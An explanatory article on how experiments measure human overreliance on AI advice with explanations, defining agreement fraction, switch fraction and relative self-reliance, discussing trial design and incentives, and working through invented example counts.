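# Measuring overreliance on AI advice that comes with explanations: agreement fraction, switch fraction and relative self-reliance

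## What relying on AI advice means and why explanations were expected to help

AI systems often advise people who make the final decision, such as a doctor reading a scan or a judge setting bail. These people can err by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. Researchers run experiments to count both errors, and many of these experiments test whether showing an explanation with the advice helps.

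Several studies in this area ask participants to decide whether a real guest wrote a review of a Chicago hotel. Before deciding, the participant reads the review and sees an AI system's answer, such as "deceptive", with the ten words that most influenced it highlighted. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used 800 genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and 800 fakes written by paid crowd workers. Their classifier judged 87% of unseen reviews correctly, while people working alone get about half right, which is no better than chance. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) used the same task, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reused Lai and Tan's data. The task suits experiments because researchers know the truth about every review and the software picks up patterns people tend to miss, such as fakes being vaguer about where things are and using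 less concrete language.

### Reliance and trust

Scharowski and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI), define reliance as behaviour that follows from a system's advice. A participant who changes an answer from "genuine" to "deceptive" on seeing the advice has relied on it, whatever they think of the system.

Most of this literature uses the definition of trust from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery. Its authors, Lee and See, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they don't, but Lee and See insist that trust guides reliance and doesn't determine it, because workload, self-confidence and circumstances also matter. An operator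 may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use an everyday example to show how trust differs from reliance. You may distrust your bank adviser but follow their advice because you think it is your best option, or trust them in general but reject a particular recommendation because you think it is a mistake.

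### Overreliance, underreliance and what counts as appropriate

Studies of AI advice call following wrong advice overreliance and rejecting right advice underreliance. Lee and See give real-world examples of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators refused automated controllers that would have helped them.

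These definitions don't settle whether a participant relied on the AI when both made the same mistake independently. Suppose a participant judges a fake review to be genuine, the AI also answers "genuine", and the participant keeps that answer. The final answer matches the wrong advice, but the advice may not have influenced it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found researchers divided over such cases. Ten studies took the "traditional" view, which counts every wrong final answer as either overreliance or underreliance. Ten took the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, which counts only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

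| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | overreliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | underreliance |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | not counted |

The remaining two studies used a "dominance" view, under which a person who drops a wrong answer for right advice shows "beneficial over-reliance". Over-reliance can therefore mean a failure in one paper and a success in another, so anyone comparing rates across studies has to check which cases each rate counts. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between the first two rows of the table, because the advice led someone away from a right answer in the first row, while the person in the second would have failed anyway.

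The term "overreliance" has taken on a broader meaning with language models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also count delegation, where a person hands over a decision they should have kept. This is a reasonable concern, but it is harder to score because there may be no right answer to compare the decision with.

Appropriate reliance here means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. Some automation researchers have instead used the term for whatever pattern of use gives the best overall result. If a machine is right 99% of the time and its operator 50%, they would call it appropriate to always follow the machine. Schemmer and colleagues trace the disagreement to the kind of mistake the machine makes. When its errors are random, nobody can identify them, so the sensible policy is to always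 follow whichever of the two is more accurate. When some errors have a pattern that a person could recognise, judging each case separately can give better results. Researchers call the ability to tell right advice from wrong advice "discrimination", and it differs from a general readiness to follow advice.

Discrimination is what makes complementary performance possible. The term refers to a person and an AI who together are more accurate than either alone:

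$$P_{\text{person with AI}} > \max(P_{\text{person}},\, P_{\text{AI}})$$

where each $P$ is an accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues go so far as to define appropriate reliance by this condition. It is a demanding one. Take an AI that is right about 87 reviews in 100. A participant who always follows it gets 87 too. One who rejects 5 of the 13 wrong answers and 3 of the 87 right ones ends up with 89. One who rejects the same 5 wrong answers but 10 right ones ends up with 82, and would have done better not to think about it at all. Right advice is so much more common than wrong advice here that a little misplaced suspicion wipes out the gain from catching errors.

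Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that people with AI help had not outperformed the AI alone in published studies. On the hotel reviews, the AI's help raised people's accuracy from 51.1% to 74.6%, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. Bansal and colleagues argued for experiments in which the person and the AI are about equally accurate, since each then has more chance to correct the other.

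### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists had a procedure for studying advice well before anyone applied it to AI. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced the judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" makes the decision and an "advisor" can only offer an opinion. The judge usually answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again.

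Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, among them the opening of the Suez Canal. In the sample question he printed, the student's first estimate is 1905 and "advisor K" offers 1830. (The canal opened in 1869, so splitting the difference would have put the student within two years of the truth.) Yaniv measured how far each person moved as a share of the distance to the advice:

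$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A student who went from 1905 to 1885 moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice and would score 20/75, or about 0.27, which was also the average score. Giving the advice and their own estimate equal weight would have scored 0.5, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than that. A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so participants can't move partway toward the advice, and experimenters count whether they switched. In both cases, the first answer shows what the person would have decided without the advice.

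Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, argued that people give advice so little weight because they know the reasons for their own opinions but not for the adviser's. If that is right, an adviser who gives reasons should have more influence, which connects the research on advice to the research on explanations.

### Kinds of explanation

In these experiments, an explanation is information meant to show why the AI gave a piece of advice. The most common kind for text is feature importance, which gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the answer. Highlighted words in a hotel review display these numbers. With a simple classifier like Lai and Tan's, the numbers come directly from the model, but more complicated models need a separate method to produce them. Two such methods are widely used.

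*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes words from the text at random, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to those changes. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built a general method on Shapley values, which come from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction from adding that word, taken over every order in which the words could be added.

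Other explanations show similar examples. In one of Lai and Tan's conditions, participants could compare the review they were judging with the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one from the training data. A third kind of explanation gives written reasons, and for some tasks it is nearly the only option. Bansal and colleagues used written reasons for questions from the American law school admission test, because highlighting the words of an argument does not show that two of its claims contradict each other.

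For text, feature importance shows which words influenced the model's prediction. The person has to judge from their own knowledge whether those words *should* have influenced it, and the case for explanations depends on their being able to do so.

### The hope and the worry

Ribeiro and colleagues make that case with a medical example. A model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor who knows the symptoms of flu can check the list and accept or reject the prediction. In another example, a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right 94% of the time on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. Bansal and colleagues describe a similar general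 hope, that people will become sceptical of advice when its explanation does not make sense.

In a small experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. This is encouraging, but the students were judging a whole classifier, not deciding case by case whether to take its advice. They also knew that snow is not part of a wolf. Someone judging whether a hotel review is fake has much less knowledge to check an explanation against. People who do no better than chance at that task can hardly be expected to know whether highlighted words such as "bathroom" and "staff" are a good reason to call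 a review fake.

Explanations might also help by teaching. Schemmer and colleagues imagine a child who has only seen big dogs and mistakes a very small one in a picture for a rat. The AI answers "dog" and highlights part of the picture. The child looks again, sees that the face is a dog's, and changes their answer. The explanation helps the child accept correct advice that they might otherwise have rejected.

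The worry is that people take the mere presence of a reason as a sign of competence. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an image classifier that labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, with an explanation that pointed to the fretboard. They remarked that this kind of explanation enhances trust even when the answer is wrong, because it shows that the classifier is not behaving unreasonably. That is a fair comment on the classifier, but the explanation also gives a person who has to name the instrument a plausible reason to accept the wrong answer. If people discount advice because they lack the adviser's reasons, as Yaniv's account holds, then supplying reasons could stop them from discounting bad advice as well as good.

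Both the hope and the worry about explanations imply that people will accept more right advice when it is explained. Their predictions differ for wrong advice, which is why relative self-reliance (RSR) matters so much in what follows. Among cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, RSR is the share in which the person kept the right answer. It should go up if explanations expose errors and down if they mostly signal competence. Schemmer and colleagues thought the balance so unclear that they declined to predict a direction for RSR. They did predict a rise in its counterpart, relative AI reliance (RAIR), which covers cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right.

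### Why trust ratings cannot settle the question

Asking people how far they trust the system is much easier than measuring their reliance on it. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate items such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" from 1 to 7 after the last review. But each rating covers the whole session, so it cannot show which pieces of advice the person followed, or whether those were the right ones to follow.

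Asking people about their trust more often does not solve this problem. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) noted that a general disposition to trust had not predicted reliance in earlier work, and set out to test whether the trust people report after one decision correlates with their readiness to switch on the next. Even if that correlation were perfect, people with high trust would accept more right advice and more wrong advice, as the paper hypothesises, so the ratings would not show how well people tell the two apart. A low rating also does not mean that people refuse advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.

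Scharowski and colleagues also argue the converse, that behaviour is a poor measure of trust. Researchers who want to know how people feel about a system should keep using questionnaires. Measuring overreliance requires evidence of people's decisions, which even records of real use often lack. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes that chatbot conversation logs record what users type next but not most of their later decisions.

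## Designing a trial in which reliance can be observed

In these experiments, a trial is one decision by one participant, such as whether a hotel review is fake. The order of events within the trial determines which measures the experimenter can compute. The choice of cases, the pay and the instructions affect how readily participants follow the advice.

### Recording a first answer

In a sequential trial, as in the judge-advisor experiments, participants give a first answer, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical version. Participants read a profile of a person, made a binary prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and gave a final prediction and a second confidence rating. In a concurrent trial, the advice is on the screen from the start and participants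 answer once. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used sequential trials and four used concurrent ones, so at least two used both.

A concurrent trial is enough to compute accuracy, the agreement fraction (the share of all decisions in which the final answer matches the advice) and the traditional rates of overreliance and underreliance. The switch fraction, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) all require an answer given before the advice is shown. Yan (2026) points out in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* that when people see the advice before answering, their agreement doesn't show that they took it.

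*AI Knows Best?* (2025) counts a decision as overreliance if the person was wrong on a question where the AI was also wrong. It reports an overreliance rate even for a control group that saw no AI advice and so had nothing to rely on. That group's rate shows how often people get such questions wrong by themselves, and only the excess over it in the other groups reflects the advice.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) notes that an experimenter who has both the first answers and the advice can also work out how accurate the best possible combination of the two would have been, and use that as a benchmark for people's final answers.

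The drawback is that giving a first answer may change the final one. Yan describes two ways this could happen. People who have worked out their own answer can compare it with the advice, which should help them notice when the advice is wrong. But they may also feel committed to their answer and reject correct advice.

Yan tested this with 240 student teachers in China, who read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third worked without AI. Each person with AI help got six right recommendations and six wrong ones. Those who answered first copied a wrong recommendation in full 25.8% of the time, against 46.8% for those who saw it first. When the recommendation was right, the two groups gave the right answer at similar rates, 65.2% and 66.2%. Answering first therefore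 greatly reduced the copying of wrong advice, with no clear loss of accuracy when the advice was right. A moderate loss is still possible, because the confidence interval runs from 40% lower odds of a right answer to 13% higher.

Other experiments show people sticking closely to their first answers. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after giving provisional diagnoses. Final diagnoses matched the AI's in 91% of cases in the first group and 89% in the second, but high agreement was almost guaranteed because most findings were absent from most X-rays. The gap was wider for findings the AI flagged as present, which the two groups accepted 71% and 65% of the time. Radiologists who gave provisional diagnoses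 changed them in only about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI.

That figure is unusually low. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) pooled six sets of results from more than 300 medical professionals, who all answered before seeing the AI's advice. They switched in 28% of disagreements, ranging from 13% for knee scans to 44% for spinal X-rays. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. An experimenter who records confidence along with the first answer can account for this.

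Relative self-reliance (RSR) measured in a sequential trial probably overstates how well people would resist wrong advice from software that displays its answer immediately. Comparing two sequential conditions, one with explanations and one without, is safer because both groups commit to an answer before they see the advice.

### The face-matching comparison

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, compared giving advice from the start with giving it after a first answer. Each of the 86 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, for 120 pairs in three blocks of 40. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was correct on 92.5% of the pairs. In one block participants had no advice, and in another the advice appeared alongside the faces. In the third, which Kokje and colleagues call conditional advice, participants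 first answered alone. They saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and then answered again.

People did better with advice than without it, and the two ways of presenting it led to similar accuracy. With conditional advice they averaged 93.17%, slightly more than the AI alone. They switched in 43.58% of the contradictions. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 83.85% of the time, and when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched 59.17% of the time. Because a pair is either a match or a mismatch, these last two figures are the relative self-reliance (RSR) and the relative AI reliance (RAIR).

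Which condition had more overreliance depends on which mistakes are counted. Participants saw and accepted wrong advice in 2.12% of all decisions when it appeared alongside the faces (concurrent advice), and in 0.9% when it was conditional. In another 1.92% of decisions in the conditional block, the participant's first answer matched the AI's wrong one, so no advice appeared and the mistake stood. The concurrent figure already includes mistakes of this kind, because they can't be separated out without a first answer. The comparable figure for conditional advice is therefore 2.82%, and on the pairs that the AI got wrong, participants were significantly less accurate with conditional advice.

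The experiment varied more than timing, because the conditional block also hid the advice whenever it agreed with the participant. An ordinary sequential trial shows the advice every time and always allows a second answer. To isolate timing, an experimenter would show the same advice on every trial in both conditions and change only the point at which it appears.

### When the explanation arrives

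The simplest way to test an explanation is to have two groups give first answers, then show both the same advice, with the explanation alongside it for only one group. Any difference between the groups beyond chance is then due to the explanation. Comparing explained advice with no AI can't isolate the explanation's effect, because the advice alone might account for the whole difference. *AI Knows Best?* had a group with no AI, a group that saw only the AI's label, and groups that also saw written reasoning, highlighting or both. The label-only group is the right baseline for judging the explanations.

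The label-only baseline is needed because people make many errors even without explanations. On questions where the AI was wrong, tutors who saw only its label were wrong 66.0% of the time, and people recruited through the online platform Prolific were wrong 75.5% of the time. If Prolific users who also saw explanations had been wrong 75% of the time, that error rate would look alarming without the baseline, even though the explanations had not raised it.

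The two groups should otherwise have the same experience. *More Isn't Always Better* made participants select the features the AI had highlighted, to check that they had read the explanation. This check is sensible, but in a comparison with unexplained advice it would give the group with explanations an extra task and more time with the advice. The group without explanations would need its own check, such as selecting the answer the AI gave.

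Some experimenters instead reveal the advice, take an answer, then reveal the explanation and ask again, to see how the same person responds to each. But this gives people another chance to change their minds, which some would do even without an explanation. In Yan's experiment, participants who saw the recommendation before answering gave their answer and then got a prompt to reread the scenario and revise if they wished, with no new information. Giving a control group a similar prompt is a possible remedy, because it would show how much switching comes from the second look.

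Another option is to let people ask for the explanation. In another experiment, with 77 participants, Kokje and colleagues always showed the AI's answer but in some blocks gave a similarity score for the two faces only on request. (They acknowledge that a score alone is a limited explanation.) People asked for it in 12.6% of trials and did worse in those trials than in the rest. They probably asked when they were sceptical of the advice, which was usually right, so the result doesn't show that the score misled them. Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between the blocks with scores on request and those with automatic scores. Experimenters should compare the conditions that people were assigned to, because those who open an explanation differ from those who don't.

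### How many mistakes the AI should make

An accurate AI produces few of the cases used to measure relative self-reliance (RSR), in which the person's initial answer is right and the AI's advice is wrong. A participant who judges 20 hotel reviews will see two or three wrong answers from the classifier, and will have initially judged perhaps one of those reviews correctly. Kokje and colleagues kept the AI's true error rate, which meant three mistakes per block of 40. The 3,440 decisions their participants made with conditional advice included about 192 cases that count toward RSR, or just over two per person, and the researchers report that they sometimes lacked the statistical power to detect effects of wrong advice.

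Trials usually include more mistakes than the AI would normally make. In Yan's study, half of the AI's recommendations were wrong. For *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) chose ten images on which people did better than the AI, ten on which the AI did better and ten on which they did about equally well. Fogliato and colleagues picked the X-rays that radiologists had disagreed about most.

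Showing participants a mistake in every second trial makes the AI seem less accurate than it would be in use. Kokje and colleagues cite earlier face-matching research by Carragher and Hancock, in which people adjusted their reliance to the AI's accuracy even when nobody had told them what it was. Participants may therefore become warier than real users, which would raise RSR and lower RAIR. Both groups in a test of explanations see the same mistakes, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the rates may not carry over to ordinary use.

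Adding mistakes to an AI's advice changes the agreement fraction even if people's behaviour stays the same. Suppose people agree with 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. They would agree with 60% of all advice if half of it were right, and with about 75% if 87% of it were right. An experimenter who adds mistakes should therefore report the results for right and wrong advice separately, and weight them by the AI's real error rate before making any claim about overall agreement or accuracy.

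The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Yan had GPT-4 draft the recommendations and then revised them so that each wrong one contained a single central error in confident, professional prose. Seven experts rated how plausible the errors looked. This gives good control over the errors, but real ones may be easier or harder to spot. Real errors also tend to fall on hard cases, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the case. In the face-matching study, people working alone were wrong about 25.58% of the pairs that the AI got wrong and 10.62% of the pairs it got right. Yan avoided this problem by preparing both a right and a wrong recommendation for every scenario, so that half the participants could see one and half the other.

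Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, made reliance observable in every trial. Their 462 participants each chose between two options six times, and the AI always recommended the option they had not chosen. The AI was therefore right exactly when the participant was wrong, so someone whose first answer was right on five of the six questions received wrong advice five times. The experiment could show that a more personal style of advice increased both helpful and harmful switching. As Mizrak and colleagues say, it could not show whether people respond to the accuracy of the advice, because accuracy never varied independently of participants' first answers.

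### Pay, feedback and stated accuracy

Most participants in these studies do the task for money, so the pay scheme affects how hard they think. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI and found that 52 mentioned a bonus, most often for accuracy. Only 12 discussed what effect the incentives might have had.

Holstein and colleagues show with a simple model why a bonus for accuracy can still encourage overreliance. Let $P_{AI}$ be the probability that the AI is right and $P_H$ the probability that the person would be right if they worked the problem out. A right answer earns $\gamma$, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and working it out takes effort worth $\lambda$. A person who only wants the best return accepts the advice whenever

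$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one earns nothing, and participants would give up a penny to avoid the effort of working out the answer themselves. The effort then equals 1/6 of the reward, or about 0.17. Someone who would be right 75% of the time alone should still accept advice that is right only 60% of the time, because the extra accuracy is worth 0.9 pence on average, less than the penny of effort. This person is overrelying on the AI without having misjudged it. Raising the stakes shrinks the ratio of effort to reward but does not reduce it to zero.

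Researchers tested three pay schemes on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants could accept the AI's answer or solve it themselves. When they earned 6 pence for every right answer, they accepted the AI's answer 50.5% of the time. When they earned 3 pence for a right answer plus 3 pence for having solved it themselves, acceptance fell to 13.0%. Under a third scheme, which offered a 6 pence bonus only where the AI's confidence was low, acceptance was 19.9%.

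Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3% respectively, partly because some people were gaming the bonus scheme. When the bonus was available on every photograph, the rate at which people chose to solve a photograph and then gave the AI's answer rose from 17.3% to 45.4%. Some of that could be honest agreement, but participants also admitted to doing it for the money. A measure of reliance based on which button people press can therefore change fourfold even if their decisions change little.

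Sequential trials have a similar weakness. If only the final answer earns money, a participant can click anything the first time and wait for the AI. Experimenters can prevent this by picking one of the two answers at random after each trial and paying for that one, so that participants have a reason to get both right. To test whether the effect of explanations depends on the stakes, experimenters can vary both in the same experiment, as in the fourth study of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). It gave each participant a low bonus for half the questions and a high one for the other half, and added a question with wrong advice so that both halves had the same number.

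Participants who get feedback after each trial learn how good the AI is. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier study by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants were told after each decision whether they had been right, and came to rely more on the AI after a run of good advice. Such feedback is useful for studying how reliance develops. A test of explanations is usually better without feedback, as in Yan's study, because feedback makes each decision depend partly on earlier trials.

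In an earlier experiment by Kokje's group, participants followed the AI more when they were told its accuracy was high, even though its real accuracy stayed the same. Every condition should therefore get the same statement about accuracy. That statement is hard to choose if the experimenter has added mistakes, because the AI's usual accuracy would be false for the cases at hand, and the true figure for those cases would make people wary. Kokje and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants only that the AI could be wrong, but that left participants to guess how accurate it was.

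### The eight combinations

A trial that records the first answer, the advice and the final answer has eight possible outcomes, because each can be right or wrong. Cabitza and colleagues write these outcomes as three digits in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A person who is right at first but follows wrong advice produces the outcome 100.

The table and the calculations that follow use invented counts for an experiment with two possible answers, such as "genuine" and "deceptive". The experiment has 200 decisions in each of two conditions, without and with explanations.

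| Code | First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What the person did | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | kept a right answer that the AI shared | 90 | 90 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | dropped a right answer that the AI shared | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | rejected wrong advice | 24 | 18 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | followed wrong advice | 6 | 12 |
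| 011 | wrong | right | right | followed right advice | 20 | 32 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | rejected right advice | 30 | 18 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | dropped a wrong answer that the AI shared | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | kept a wrong answer that the AI shared | 30 | 30 |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree, which is why RAIR and RSR use only the four middle rows. Confidence ratings can recover a little information from the other rows. Cabitza and colleagues count a 111 as appropriate reliance if the person became more confident after seeing the advice, and a 000 if they became less confident.

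When a task has more than two possible answers, the codes don't distinguish some cases. A person and an AI can both be wrong in different ways, so a trial coded 000 might be one in which the person switched from one wrong answer to another. Yan's participants chose from four plans and four reasons, and when the advice was wrong, about a fifth of their final answers were neither correct nor fully matched the advice.

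In the invented experiment, the AI is right in 140 of the 200 decisions and people's first answers are right in 120. Both are right in 90, only the AI is right in 50, only the person is right in 30, and both are wrong in 30. These numbers are the same in both conditions, though two groups of real participants would differ somewhat by chance. People always keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, which is a mild simplification for a task with two answers. Without explanations, they switch to right advice in 20 of the 50 disagreements where the AI is right and to wrong advice in 6 of the 30 where it is wrong. With explanations, they switch to right advice in 32 of the 50 and to wrong advice in 12 of the 30.

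## Computing the agreement fraction and the switch fraction

The agreement fraction and the switch fraction are the simplest measures of how much people follow advice. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, defined them as follows:

$$\text{agreement fraction} = \frac{\text{decisions where the final answer matches the advice}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

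$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{decisions where the person switched to the advice}}{\text{decisions where the first answer differed from the advice}}$$

In the invented experiment without explanations, the final answer matches the advice in the 90 decisions coded 111, the 20 coded 011, the 6 coded 100 and the 30 coded 000. The total is 146 of 200 decisions, an agreement fraction of 0.73. With explanations, the four counts are 90, 32, 12 and 30, for a total of 164 of 200, or 0.82.

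In each condition, people's first answer differed from the AI's advice in 80 decisions. They switched to the AI's advice in 26 of these decisions without explanations and in 44 with explanations, so the switch fractions are 0.325 and 0.55 respectively.

Anyone comparing switch fractions across papers should check the denominator. The main text of the review by Raees and Papangelis loosely describes the measure as the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice, but the formula in its appendix divides by the number of initial disagreements. In the invented data, dividing by all 200 decisions would give switch fractions of 0.13 and 0.22.

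### Matches that would have happened anyway

In the invented data, people's first answers already matched the AI's in 120 of the 200 decisions. If they had ignored the advice, their agreement fraction would still have been 0.60, so most of the 0.73 is not due to the advice.

The problem is worse on easier tasks. Suppose a person and an AI each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of questions even if the person never sees the advice. That equals the agreement fraction of the group with explanations.

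If people keep every answer that the AI shares, as they do in the invented data, the two fractions have a simple relationship. Let $m$ be the share of first answers that match the advice, $S$ the switch fraction and $A$ the agreement fraction. Then

$$A = m + (1 - m)S$$

Without explanations this gives 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.325 = 0.73. When $m$ is the same in two conditions, the difference in agreement is $(1-m)$ times the difference in switching, so here a rise of 22.5 percentage points in switching raises agreement by only 9 points. Experimenters who report an agreement fraction should also report $m$, so that readers can see how much agreement there was before anyone saw the advice.

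### How stated accuracy changes following

Yin and colleagues used both fractions to find out whether people follow a model more when told it is accurate. They recruited 1,994 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one of the two daters wanted to see the other again. The descriptions gave both daters' ages and backgrounds, what the dater in question looked for in a partner, and how that dater had rated the other. After answering, participants saw the model's prediction and could change their answer.

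Some participants read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier dates, and others got no figure. The researchers had built four models that had those accuracies on 500 other daters, but they chose 40 dates on which all four made the same predictions, so every participant received the same advice. Half the participants earned a flat fee of $1.50 plus 10 cents for each correct final answer, and half earned only the fee.

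Over the first 20 dates, people followed the model more when its stated accuracy was high. The stated accuracy accounted for 3.6% of the variation between participants in agreement and 6.1% in switching. With so many participants, effects this large were very unlikely to arise by chance. Nearly all the significant differences were between people who had read 90% or 95% and people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. The bonus made no significant difference.

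Participants then saw a screen with their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. Over the next 20 dates the stated accuracy mattered much less, accounting for 0.7% of the variation in agreement and 1.4% in switching. In another experiment with 757 people, some learned halfway through that the model had been right only 55% of the time. After that, the accuracy they had originally read, 60% or 90%, no longer made a significant difference.

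Because the groups received identical advice, the quality of the predictions can't explain why some groups followed them more. The experiment is good evidence that a claim about accuracy changes behaviour, and the two fractions are suitable for measuring that change. They don't show whether the extra switches improved people's answers. Only 68 of 1,994 participants had been at least as accurate as the model over the first 20 dates, so most would probably have gained from following it more. But that conclusion comes from the accuracy figures, and the fractions would have been the same if people had switched mainly when the model was wrong.

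### The same fractions with very different accuracy

In the invented data for decisions with explanations, an agreement fraction of 0.82 and a switch fraction of 0.55 are compatible with accuracy anywhere from 52% to 82%. People switched 44 times, 32 times to right advice and 12 times to wrong advice, and their final answers were right in 140 of 200 decisions, or 70%. If all 44 switches had been to right advice, accuracy would have been 82%. If people had instead accepted all 30 pieces of wrong advice in the disagreements and only 14 pieces of right advice, accuracy would have been 52%.

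Accuracy after initial disagreement, which papers often shorten to "Accuracy-wid", adds some of the missing information:

$$\text{accuracy after initial disagreement} = \frac{\text{right final answers after an initial disagreement}}{\text{initial disagreements}}$$

Without explanations, people ended up right in 24 + 20 = 44 of the 80 disagreements, or 0.55. With explanations, they ended up right in 18 + 32 = 50, or 0.625. Ma, Wang and colleagues used this measure in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024). They call it stringent and point out that it depends less on people's initial accuracy than ordinary overreliance rates do. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju also reported it, alongside agreement and switching, in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023).

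The measure still depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree. In the invented data, the AI is right in 50 of the 80 disagreements, so a participant who switched every time without reading any explanations would also score 0.625. One who never switched would score 0.375. Any reported score should come with these two benchmarks.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
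|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 146/200 = 0.73 | 164/200 = 0.82 |
| Switch fraction | 26/80 = 0.325 | 44/80 = 0.55 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 44/80 = 0.55 | 50/80 = 0.625 |
| Accuracy of all final answers | 134/200 = 0.67 | 140/200 = 0.70 |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) divide the disagreements further, according to which of the two was right.

### When the two fractions disagree

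*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports different results for agreement and switching in the same experiment. The experiment tested whether people would follow an AI more selectively if they saw its confidence in each prediction, or which facts had influenced the prediction.

Their participants predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as occupation and marital status, and showed how many in ten people with each attribute earned above that amount. These figures substituted for an expert's background knowledge. Participants practised on 20 profiles with feedback and then judged 40 more, earning 5 cents for each right final answer and losing 2 cents for each wrong one. The researchers deliberately included many profiles on which the AI was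 unsure, which lowered its accuracy from 84% to 75%. People alone were right 65% of the time.

The first experiment had 72 participants in eight groups of nine. The groups differed in whether they saw the AI's confidence, whether they saw its prediction, and whether the model used marital status. Seeing the confidence made people switch more (p = .035), mainly when it was above 80%. Neither of the other two differences between groups significantly affected switching. Final accuracy did not improve, probably because people also struggled with the profiles on which the AI was unsure, and so had little to offer in its place. (In groups that did not see the prediction, people had to decide whether to hand the decision over blind. For them, Zhang and colleagues counted the share of all trials handed over as the switch percentage, which is a different quantity under the same name.)

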